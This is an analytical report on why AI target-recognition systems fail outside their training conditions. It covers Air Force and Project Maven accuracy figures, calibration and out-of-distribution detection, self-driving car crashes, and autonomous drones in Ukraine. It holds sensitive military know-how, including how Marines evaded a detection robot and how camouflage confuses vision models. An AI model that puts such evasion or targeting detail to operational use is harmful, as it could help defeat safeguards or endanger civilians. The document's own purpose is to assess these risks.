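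Models trained on the simulated images do well on the measured ones. *IRASNet* (2024) reports 97.4% accuracy for a method that suppresses clutter inside the network, and 94.6% for a standard radar network without that method. Using the ground to identify the vehicle probably explains little of this accuracy. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes the simulated ground as a uniform random rough surface, so it should not reveal which vehicle stands on it. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) warns that SAMPLE may share MSTAR's background problem, but that should mainly affect models trained on the measured images.

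The conditions were unusually favourable in other ways. The pairs cover depression angles of only 14° to 17° and less than a quarter of the compass, and they include no variants of any vehicle. SAMPLE's makers also shifted the measured images so that each vehicle was in the same position as in the simulation. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) objects that this requires knowing the type of vehicle beforehand, which is what the classifier is supposed to identify.

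The simulations were close to the measurements because their makers had detailed information about the vehicles the radar had imaged. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) and *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) both consider this unlikely in an actual operation, where the vehicles may differ significantly from the models. For example, a crew can weld extra armour onto a T-72 in an afternoon. An engineer can simulate the tank from every angle and on any ground, but only in the configurations that somebody has thought to model.

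## Air Force and Project Maven target recognition outside the training conditions

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the US Air Force, described an experimental target-recognition program that failed when its view of the target changed. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports his remarks. The Air Force first tried the program on data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. It then used data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate perhaps 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

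An operator who trusted that confidence would expect 10 errors in 100 identifications, but the program would make 75. If it was about equally confident in every answer, the operator would have no way to pick out the 25 correct ones. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* points out that soldiers who know from testing that a camera mistakes trees for civilians can watch for that mistake. If an error never appeared in testing, they may have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

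Simpson's account seems to be the only public record of the experiment, and later reports repeat it. He did not give the type of sensor, the number of images or how the Air Force counted a success. The 90% could be the program's average confidence score or the success rate its developers expected from earlier results. The cause of the drop is also uncertain because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. A change of angle alone can cause a drop this large, as it did with Shaya's radar networks. Simpson's 25% figure described a test, although a 2026 article in Air Force Times presents it as accuracy in real conditions.

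Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on automated target detection. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, explained in the Defense One article that brittleness arises when too much of the training data comes from one vantage point. Armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery and very little other imagery. Adding near-vertical images would probably have fixed this failure, if they were available.

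### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven is a US military programme, begun in April 2017, that uses computer vision to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video and other imagery. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes its first deployment. The team trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East, then used them at an undisclosed location in the same region on video from a small ScanEagle drone. A few days in, the algorithms identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. The team refined them six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%.

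Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that the new area differed slightly from the training video. It might have more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that did not appear in that video. The updates helped quickly, but they relied on analysts who watched the video and corrected the program's mistakes. The 80% figure also comes from the place the team had just adapted the program to, so accuracy may have been lower elsewhere. An autonomous weapon on its first mission in a new area would not have had that week of corrections.

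The most widely repeated figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Air Force Times's account of that report, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy drops below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes the 60% and 84% figures as test results and says the analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

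On these figures, Maven makes 40 errors in 100 identifications, while the analysts make 16. In bad conditions, Maven makes more than 70. Air Force Times gives no figure for analysts in the same conditions, so part of that increase may be due to images that are hard for anyone to identify. The percentages also don't distinguish between two kinds of error. Maven may be missing 40 of every 100 tanks, which lets targets escape, or it may be wrong about 40 of every 100 objects it reports as tanks, which could lead to an attack on something else.

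There seem to be no newer public figures for recognition accuracy, although the military now uses Maven much more. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who says the system went from processing about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds. Manson describes an army targeter who found himself repeatedly clicking "accept" with little idea why the system had flagged each target. The current system may be more accurate than the one in the 2024 report, but analysts may have less time to catch its errors.

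In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia after it was introduced there in December 2017. Harm increased during that period, but this does not establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, and Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts.

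Shabibi also recounts a 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, drawing on Manson's book about Maven. During a raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and severely injured a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, a test of Maven's accuracy at finding vehicles would still count the detection as a success, because it does not measure whether the people inside are fighters.

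### Why confidence misleads after a shift

Among all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. To measure calibration, researchers sort n test answers into bins B₁, …, B_M by confidence, for example 80–90% and 90–100%. They then compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a bin, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 300 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 270 right, and gives another 100 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 70 right. Its ECE is 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.10, or about 0.06. If Simpson's program was 90% confident in every answer, its ECE in the second test was 0.65.

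An ECE measured on held-out data applies only to the distribution the data came from. In the example of tanks on sand and trucks on grass, suppose a network makes the best possible use of both shape and ground. For a tank shape on sand, the shape gives odds of 9 to 1 for a tank and the sand gives 19 to 1. The combined odds are 171 to 1, so the network is 99.4% confident, and in the training region it is right on 99.4% of such images.

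In a region where 95% of tanks stand on grass and 95% of trucks on sand, the network still multiplies 9 by 19 and reports 99.4%. The sand now points to a truck, so the true odds are 9 to 19, and the network is right only 32% of the time. The same calculation for all combinations of shape and ground gives these results:

| Region | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training region | 95% | 95% | 0 |
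| Half of each vehicle type on each ground | 84% | 50% | 0.34 |
| Link between vehicle and ground reversed | 72% | 5% | 0.67 |

The network is perfectly calibrated where it was trained, but in the reversed region it is about as overconfident as Simpson's program. The network itself has not changed, so its confidence still depends on how reliable each cue was in training, even though the cues are now less reliable.

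Engineers can recalibrate a model by rescaling its confidence scores to match its accuracy on a held-out set. This corrects the scores for data like that set, but correcting them for a new region requires labelled images from that region. D'Amour and colleagues found with retinal-scan models that good calibration on familiar cameras is weak evidence of good calibration on a new one.

### Scoring how familiar an image looks

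The network's average confidence falls from 95% to 72% as the ground changes. This is much smaller than the loss of accuracy, but it suggests that low confidence could serve as a warning. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection builds on this idea. A detector scores how familiar each input looks and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine the two main families of detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

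The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence. The last layer of a network produces a number z for each of its K classes, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The familiarity score is the largest of these probabilities. If the numbers for tank, truck and bus are 5, 2 and 1, the largest probability is about 94%. If they are 2, 1.5 and 1, it is about 51%. A detector with a threshold of 80% would accept the first image and reject the second. This baseline is still competitive with more elaborate methods. Its weakness is that the probabilities cover only the known classes, so the probability for an image of a tractor has to be divided among tank, truck and bus.

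Feature-distance methods look one step earlier, at the list of features e(x) that the network computes before its last layer. The developer records the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c and the matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance of a new image from the training data is then

d(x) = minimum over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which measures the difference in each feature relative to how much that feature usually varies. If the features vary independently, a difference of 10 adds 1 to the squared distance when the feature's standard deviation is 10, and 100 when it is 1. The detector rejects images that are too far from every class.

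Researchers usually score detectors with two measures. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random familiar image a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, and lower is better.

### Why detectors miss inputs close to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that neither family of methods measures whether an image comes from a different distribution than the training data. Softmax confidence measures how strongly a network favors one of its trained classes over the others, and feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal representation of the image is. An image from a different distribution can still produce a confident prediction and an ordinary representation.

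The researchers demonstrated this with a small network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It told these apart with 95% accuracy, but nothing in the task required it to learn how cats differ from dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis detector scored an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network trained to tell tanks from trucks could similarly classify a tracked excavator as a tank.

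The problem is less extreme in larger networks but does not disappear. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the average FPR@95 for detectors based on confidence was over 60%. At that rate, a detector checking 900 familiar vehicles and 100 unfamiliar ones would wrongly reject 45 of the familiar vehicles and accept at least 60 of the unfamiliar ones. For a language model that classified 96.3% of its usual sentence pairs correctly, FPR@95 was above 95% on one outside dataset and above 92% on another. At 95%, a detector accepts familiar and unfamiliar inputs equally often, so it cannot tell them apart.

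Detectors also reject familiar inputs that are ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network's uncertainty about the label is reasonable. Li and colleagues found that detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. A detector could likewise reject a familiar tank half hidden by a truck but accept a civilian vehicle that the network confidently labels a tank.

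Choosing better features would help if developers knew what outside data to expect. When the researchers kept only the features that best separated ImageNet from a particular outside dataset, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one outside dataset made the detector worse on others.

Several common remedies have the same limitation. One is to add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly placed bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but it could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice. Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved detection of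 most of the new classes but lowered accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%. A military system trained this way might detect unfamiliar vehicles better but recognise tanks in fog less accurately.

Larger models and more varied training data improve detection, though slowly on the hardest tests. To find the limit, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage a real detector would not have. Even with features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale image data, the classifier's AUC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect, because the features of some unfamiliar images looked the same as those of familiar ones. They conclude that no detector using those features can close that gap.

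Li and colleagues call the whole approach fundamentally flawed. Their experiments show that these detectors cannot guarantee a warning, but a detector that flags 40% of unfamiliar vehicles is still useful if nobody treats the absence of a warning as proof of safety. Misses matter most for inputs close to the training data, which for a target classifier include civilian vehicles shaped like military ones.

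### Could a weapon know when to hold fire?

A weapon could arguably avoid many of these errors because it does not have to classify every object it detects. A hospital needs a diagnosis for every patient, but a drone can fly past a vehicle it does not recognize. Its designers can therefore set a much stricter threshold than one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so that it makes fewer mistakes but misses some targets.

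A weapon can also use information from outside the image. In Simpson's test, the people running the program knew they had changed the sensor and the angle. A simple rule, with no neural network, could have accepted only the original sensor within the range of angles in the training data, and it would have rejected every image in the second test. Similar rules could cover location, season, light and visibility, and would stop a weapon from firing in the kind of weather where Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. In effect, such rules build the limits of its operational design domain into the weapon. Shaya's proposed check on radar angles works this way.

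Developers can also prepare for objects that a system is likely to mistake for targets. The extra class in the experiment by Li and colleagues worked when its examples resembled the inputs the network later received. A developer who knows where a weapon will operate can photograph the local buses, ambulances and tractors and train the system not to target them.

A stricter threshold helps only if unfamiliar inputs tend to score lower than familiar ones. For the network that could not tell dogs from cats, raising the threshold would reject both at nearly the same rate. A weapon with this problem would attack fewer vehicles, but about the same share of its attacks would be mistakes. Rules about sensors and weather cover only what an instrument can measure, so a new model of civilian truck, seen from a familiar angle on a clear day, would pass all of them.

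Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a military AI system can pass a prototype demonstration in an operational environment and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. They argue that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while the failures of AI systems depend on context and are hard to anticipate.

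A weapon could therefore probably detect that it should hold fire when its sensor, angle or weather is outside tested limits, but it could not be relied on to detect that an object is unfamiliar. Holding fire can also be unsafe, because a ship's gun that does not fire at an unfamiliar incoming missile leaves the crew undefended.

### Marines, cardboard boxes and tyres

All these safeguards are harder to design when an opponent is trying to defeat them. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of a robot that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed to detect people. According to WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a summary of the book, the robot trained for a week to identify US Marines in the field. The Marines then had to reach the robot and touch it without being detected.

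Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more approached under a cardboard box while giggling audibly, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. Phil Root, a DARPA official who described the test to Scharre, said the system did not detect any of the eight Marines.

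This anecdote comes from one participant and involves only eight people in one exercise. It doesn't include how often the system detected Marines who walked normally. The training data showed people walking, so the system had learned to recognise people walking, whereas a human guard would probably have been suspicious of a box with giggling coming from inside it. The Marines needed no knowledge of the algorithm to change how they looked to the sensor.

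An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might not have helped, because boxes and small trees are ordinary parts of a landscape. Only their movement towards the robot was unusual. A system that tracked movement or body heat might have detected some of the Marines. If its designers instead made it flag every unfamiliar object, an opponent could scatter such objects to keep it constantly holding fire or requesting help.

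Similar tricks may work on vehicles and aircraft. In The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Moore, the technology chief at US Central Command, says many computer-vision models have trouble recognising a plane from above once tyres cover its wings. Her example suggests that tyres can confuse such models, but it does not show that they have saved a Russian aircraft from a missile. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where targets are in the open.

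In these cases the system misses a target, which defeats the weapon but does not by itself endanger civilians. Mistaking something else for a target is more dangerous. Popular Science describes a 2020 demonstration in which a sensor company's targeting algorithm marked a person walking and a tree as identical targets. Training systems to detect disguised soldiers could make such errors more common, because a system that learns to treat some moving boxes and branches as people will sometimes mistake a farmer carrying a box for a soldier.

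An army can add somersaults, boxes and fir trees to its training data once it has seen them. Maven's first round of corrections took about eight days, with analysts on hand to point out mistakes caused by scrubland rather than by deliberate deception.

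## Self-driving cars as evidence about weapons

Maven's team spent about a week correcting its software for one new area. Companies that operate driverless cars have made similar corrections for years, and US regulators require them to report their crashes. Armed forces rarely publish their systems' failures, so Missy Cummings, the former Navy aviator who commented on the Air Force test, uses the record of driverless cars instead. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she argues that AI in weapons will have the same kinds of reliability problems.

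### Cummings's four kinds of crash

Cummings sorts the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four categories:

| Category | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | A car brakes hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the vehicle behind runs into it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | Another driver knocks a pedestrian into the car's path |
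| Missed detections | 10% | A car runs into a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | A car detects a cyclist but chooses an unsafe path around the bicycle |

Nobody knows what causes the false detections, though there is some evidence that shadows do, and glare from a low sun may contribute. A rear-end collision is only a possible sign of a false detection, because a car that brakes for a real hazard can also get hit from behind.

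Cummings's main example of unexpected actions is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, failed to detect that she was underneath, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cummings, the software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, yet the car sped up.

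Cummings says developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which caused 17% of the crashes. The other two problems emerged after the cars reached public roads. She concludes that armies may never discover such failures if they test weapons only in simulation.

She considers a ban impractical because weapons can use the same AI as home devices and aircraft route planners. Since weapons move too fast for people to supervise them in action, she wants people to certify them beforehand. That would require physical test ranges, specific test protocols, and partnerships among the United Nations, NATO and interested countries. She also wants more openness, and points out that airlines solved problems with automation in the 1990s partly by sharing accident reports. She considers generative AI especially unsuitable for weapons, but the studies she cites on its reasoning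 date from 2024 or earlier.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The SUV was driving itself at 39 mph when it hit her. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

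The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her and predicted her path as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
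| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

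The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over, but it did not alert the driver when that second began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown with 0.2 seconds left.

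Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. Cummings's largest category consists of possible cases of such manoeuvres. Making a car less likely to brake for shadows may also make it slower to brake for people.

The software also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared per second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, under this limit, braking without the delay would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted afterwards, the same maximum braking and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

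The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. With the standard braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

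The safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely watched the videos that would have shown a driver using a phone. The safety driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and studies cited by the NTSB found that people monitor automation less well when it rarely fails.

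### Which parts of the failure were learned

The unstable labels were probably the only part of this failure that came from machine learning. A person walking beside a bicycle at night may have been rare in the training data, but the NTSB does not describe those data, so something other than a distribution shift could have made the labels unstable. Discarding earlier positions, making little allowance for people who cross between junctions, delaying the brakes and disabling Volvo's system were engineering decisions, and staffing and supervision were management decisions. Uber even trained its drivers to watch for people crossing between junctions, and the drivers encountered them routinely.

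Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly, braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

Keeping the history makes the car less dependent on the label. This is a sensible fix for a car, which has to avoid a woman with a bicycle however the software classifies her. It would help a weapon much less, because the decision to attack depends on what the object is. Designers could still program a weapon to hold fire when the label keeps changing.

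### Waymo's crash rates

Cummings's categories describe how self-driving cars crash but not how often. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published extensive figures on that. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo's research programme, covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers.

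Waymo's *Safety Impact* page applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
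| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

These intervals come from a simple calculation that treats the human rates as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in those rates. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because people do not report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

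The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so matching them is a modest standard. An insurance study, which Waymo says the insurer Swiss Re carried out in collaboration with the company, also made a stricter comparison, with people driving recent models that have modern driver assistance. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's injury claims over 25.3 million miles were 92% below those of drivers in general and 90% below those of drivers in the newer cars.

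Waymo was therefore involved in producing all of these results. However, it must report its crashes to the federal regulator, and it publishes enough data for others to repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also did its own study, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, as Streetsblog USA (2026) reports. Crashes overall fell by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, possibly because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The institute is not completely independent of Waymo, whose page quotes the institute's chief research officer in a section on research partners.

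Waymo's figures weaken one of Cummings's arguments. She is concerned that other vehicles rear-end self-driving cars in 50% of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers. But the share of one type of crash can rise because other types have become rarer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the regulator, notes that such a comparison does not measure rates. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but they happen about half as often per mile as they do with human drivers. Waymo's cars may still brake for obstacles that aren't there, but this has not made rear-end injuries more common than they are with human drivers.

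Cummings also rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because every company relies on remote staff to help its cars. The injury counts are unaffected, but they reflect how the cars and staff perform together, so they are weaker evidence about a weapon that has to operate without such help.

### Stopped school buses

A low crash rate can hide a serious failure in a rare situation. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing the road. Cummings, citing a December 2025 report in The Hill, says that Waymo had to recall its whole fleet, but that nobody was injured, so the failure did not affect Waymo's injury figures.

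Stopped school buses were a familiar problem for developers. In 2018, Uber's test drivers could already use a tablet to tag unusual events, such as a stopped school bus, according to the NTSB. Cummings classes Waymo's failure as a planning mistake, in which the car senses the scene correctly but does the wrong thing. If she is right, better object recognition would not have prevented it. A weapon with a low average error rate could similarly fail whenever it encounters an ambulance parked among tanks, and those failures would barely raise the average.

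### Keeping cars in familiar conditions

Waymo's results apply only within the operational design domain it has declared for its cars. Under US federal policy, which introduced the concept for cars in 2016, a domain should specify speeds, types of road, geographic area and environmental conditions. Uber's domain in Tempe allowed speeds up to 45 mph and driving at night, but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The software would start only on mapped routes, but the safety drivers had to enforce the weather limits.

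The Tempe crash happened inside all of these limits, on a route that Uber's test fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Uber had defined its domain by roads and weather, but the software failed because of what a person did on the road.

Detailed maps reduce distribution shift by recording much of the scene in advance. Uber's staff first drove each route by hand while the car's sensors recorded kerbs, signs, traffic signals and buildings. The software later compared its sensor readings with this map to confirm the car's position and adapt to small changes. It therefore had fewer new things to recognise, but it still had to recognise people and vehicles on the spot.

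Remote help can cover some situations that training did not. Waymo's cars, for example, can contact a person for more information in difficult or uncommon situations. But the software has to detect when help is needed, and out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, often miss them. In the Tempe crash, the software in Uber's test car detected the danger too late for anyone to help.

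Expanding gradually lets a company learn about each new area before adding the next. Waymo says its safety performance held up as its operating environment changed substantially, and gives Atlanta as an example. Over more than 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and no crashes with serious injuries. The second result is weak evidence, because human drivers would have had only about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time. Waymo's figures also exclude freeways, and its cities get no appreciable snow, so its record is little evidence of how its cars would perform on freeways or in snow.

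### What an army could copy

An army could copy much of this for a weapon that defends a fixed base. It could map the surroundings, record the local traffic for months, test the weapon there without ammunition, and keep staff on a secure link. It could widen the permitted conditions one at a time and stage rare situations on physical test ranges, which Cummings recommends. It could also give an independent body the power to investigate errors, as the NTSB investigated the crash in Tempe. None of this requires the opponent's cooperation, although an attack on the base could still bring new conditions.

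Much less of what helps self-driving cars work reliably would work for a weapon sent into enemy territory. An army cannot drive the same enemy road 50,000 times before it uses the weapon, and its maps may be out of date after a day of shelling. The enemy can jam the link to remote staff, and a fast weapon may have to act before they could answer. Other road users mostly want to avoid a collision and will often compensate for a car's mistake, while an opponent adapts in order to cause mistakes.

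Evidence about weapons would also accumulate much more slowly. Suppose an army wants 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred of a weapon's attacks will hit the wrong object. Even if the weapon made no mistakes, the army would need about 300 attacks in conditions like those in which it would be used, and somebody would have to confirm what each attack hit. To show that the weapon errs less often than soldiers, the army would also need the soldiers' error rate in similar attacks. Waymo could calculate human drivers' crash rate from police crash records and traffic counts, but comparable records don't seem to exist for soldiers.

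## Drones that select targets in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main military argument for autonomy is that it lets drones keep working without a radio link. Most drones there need a constant link to an operator, but both armies jam these links, and hills and distance can also cut them. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that most drones drift off course or crash when they lose the link. Engineers on both sides have therefore moved parts of the operator's work to software on the drone. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Russia and Ukraine have focused increasingly on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023.

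CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that in 2022 Russian jamming cut the range and communications of the X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies. Skydio had followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, written for places like Iraq and Afghanistan, where enemies did little or no jamming. Like the failures of machine-learning systems outside their training conditions, this one came from conditions the design had not allowed for, though it did not involve machine learning.

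Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. Flying an attack drone by hand takes many hours of practice, but CSIS reports that people can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

### Guidance to a target that a person chose

The most common form of autonomy covers only the end of the flight. An operator flies the drone towards the target, finds it in the video and marks it. Software then steers the drone the rest of the way, even if jamming cuts the link. Euromaidan Press' *“We try anything that can kill more Russians.” New Ukraine AI drones* puts this final stretch at 100 to 1,000 metres.

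A simple tracker can do this by storing the marked patch of the image, finding the closest match in each new frame and steering to keep it in the centre. It may lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar object nearby. But it doesn't have to classify the target, so it can still follow a type of vehicle missing from the training data.

CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also says that an attack now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, because if each drone has the same independent chance p of hitting, an army needs an average of 1/p drones per hit, which is 5 to 10 at the lower rates and about 1.3 to 1.4 at the higher ones.

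The size of the improvement is less certain. CSIS describes it as three to four times, but its own ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. David Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a rise from 30–50% to around 80%, which is closer to a doubling. CSIS relied on dozens of interviews, some with drone manufacturers, so its figures are probably estimates from practice rather than results of a controlled trial. They also allow for some inaccuracy, since Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

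Even if the figures are right, they are not evidence that software can choose targets well, because they measure how often a drone reaches the target its operator chose.

A drawback of this kind of guidance is that the operator cannot call off the attack once the link is gone. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes a minute to cover the last kilometre, and a civilian car could drive up to the target in that time.

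### Software that recognises targets

To select a target, software has to detect objects, classify them and decide which to attack. Ukrainian companies already sell products that do the first two. CSIS describes a kit called ZIR, a camera and computer about the size of a bar of soap that fits many kinds of drone. Its model was trained on open-source data to recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. The kit can lock on to a target from 1 km away.

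With an operator in charge, these labels are suggestions. If the software selects the target, someone has to decide before launch which labels permit an attack, and the drone may then attack a minivan that the software has labelled an armoured vehicle. Letting the software select targets may require little new hardware. ZIR's makers are working towards a drone that can fly to a specified zone without communication, then find and attack targets there.

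Better recognition can also help people keep control. CSIS reports that the range at which drones can recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in good conditions. An operator who can mark a target from farther away is more likely to do so before losing the link.

Ukrainian developers mostly train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips and be retrained quickly. This may make each version more brittle, since varied training data seemed to be the main source of CLIP's robustness. But a company that receives new combat footage can retrain its model when the season or the enemy's equipment changes. CSIS says the models need such updates continually because opponents keep getting better at avoiding detection.

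CSIS is inconsistent about how well the software handles deception. It says AI counters decoys and camouflage that can fool the human eye, but also lists them among the main obstacles, because inflatable tanks and false artillery positions confuse both algorithms and operators. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense cities also cause problems.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the people who examined the wreckage concluded that nobody was steering the drone and that its software had selected the final target.

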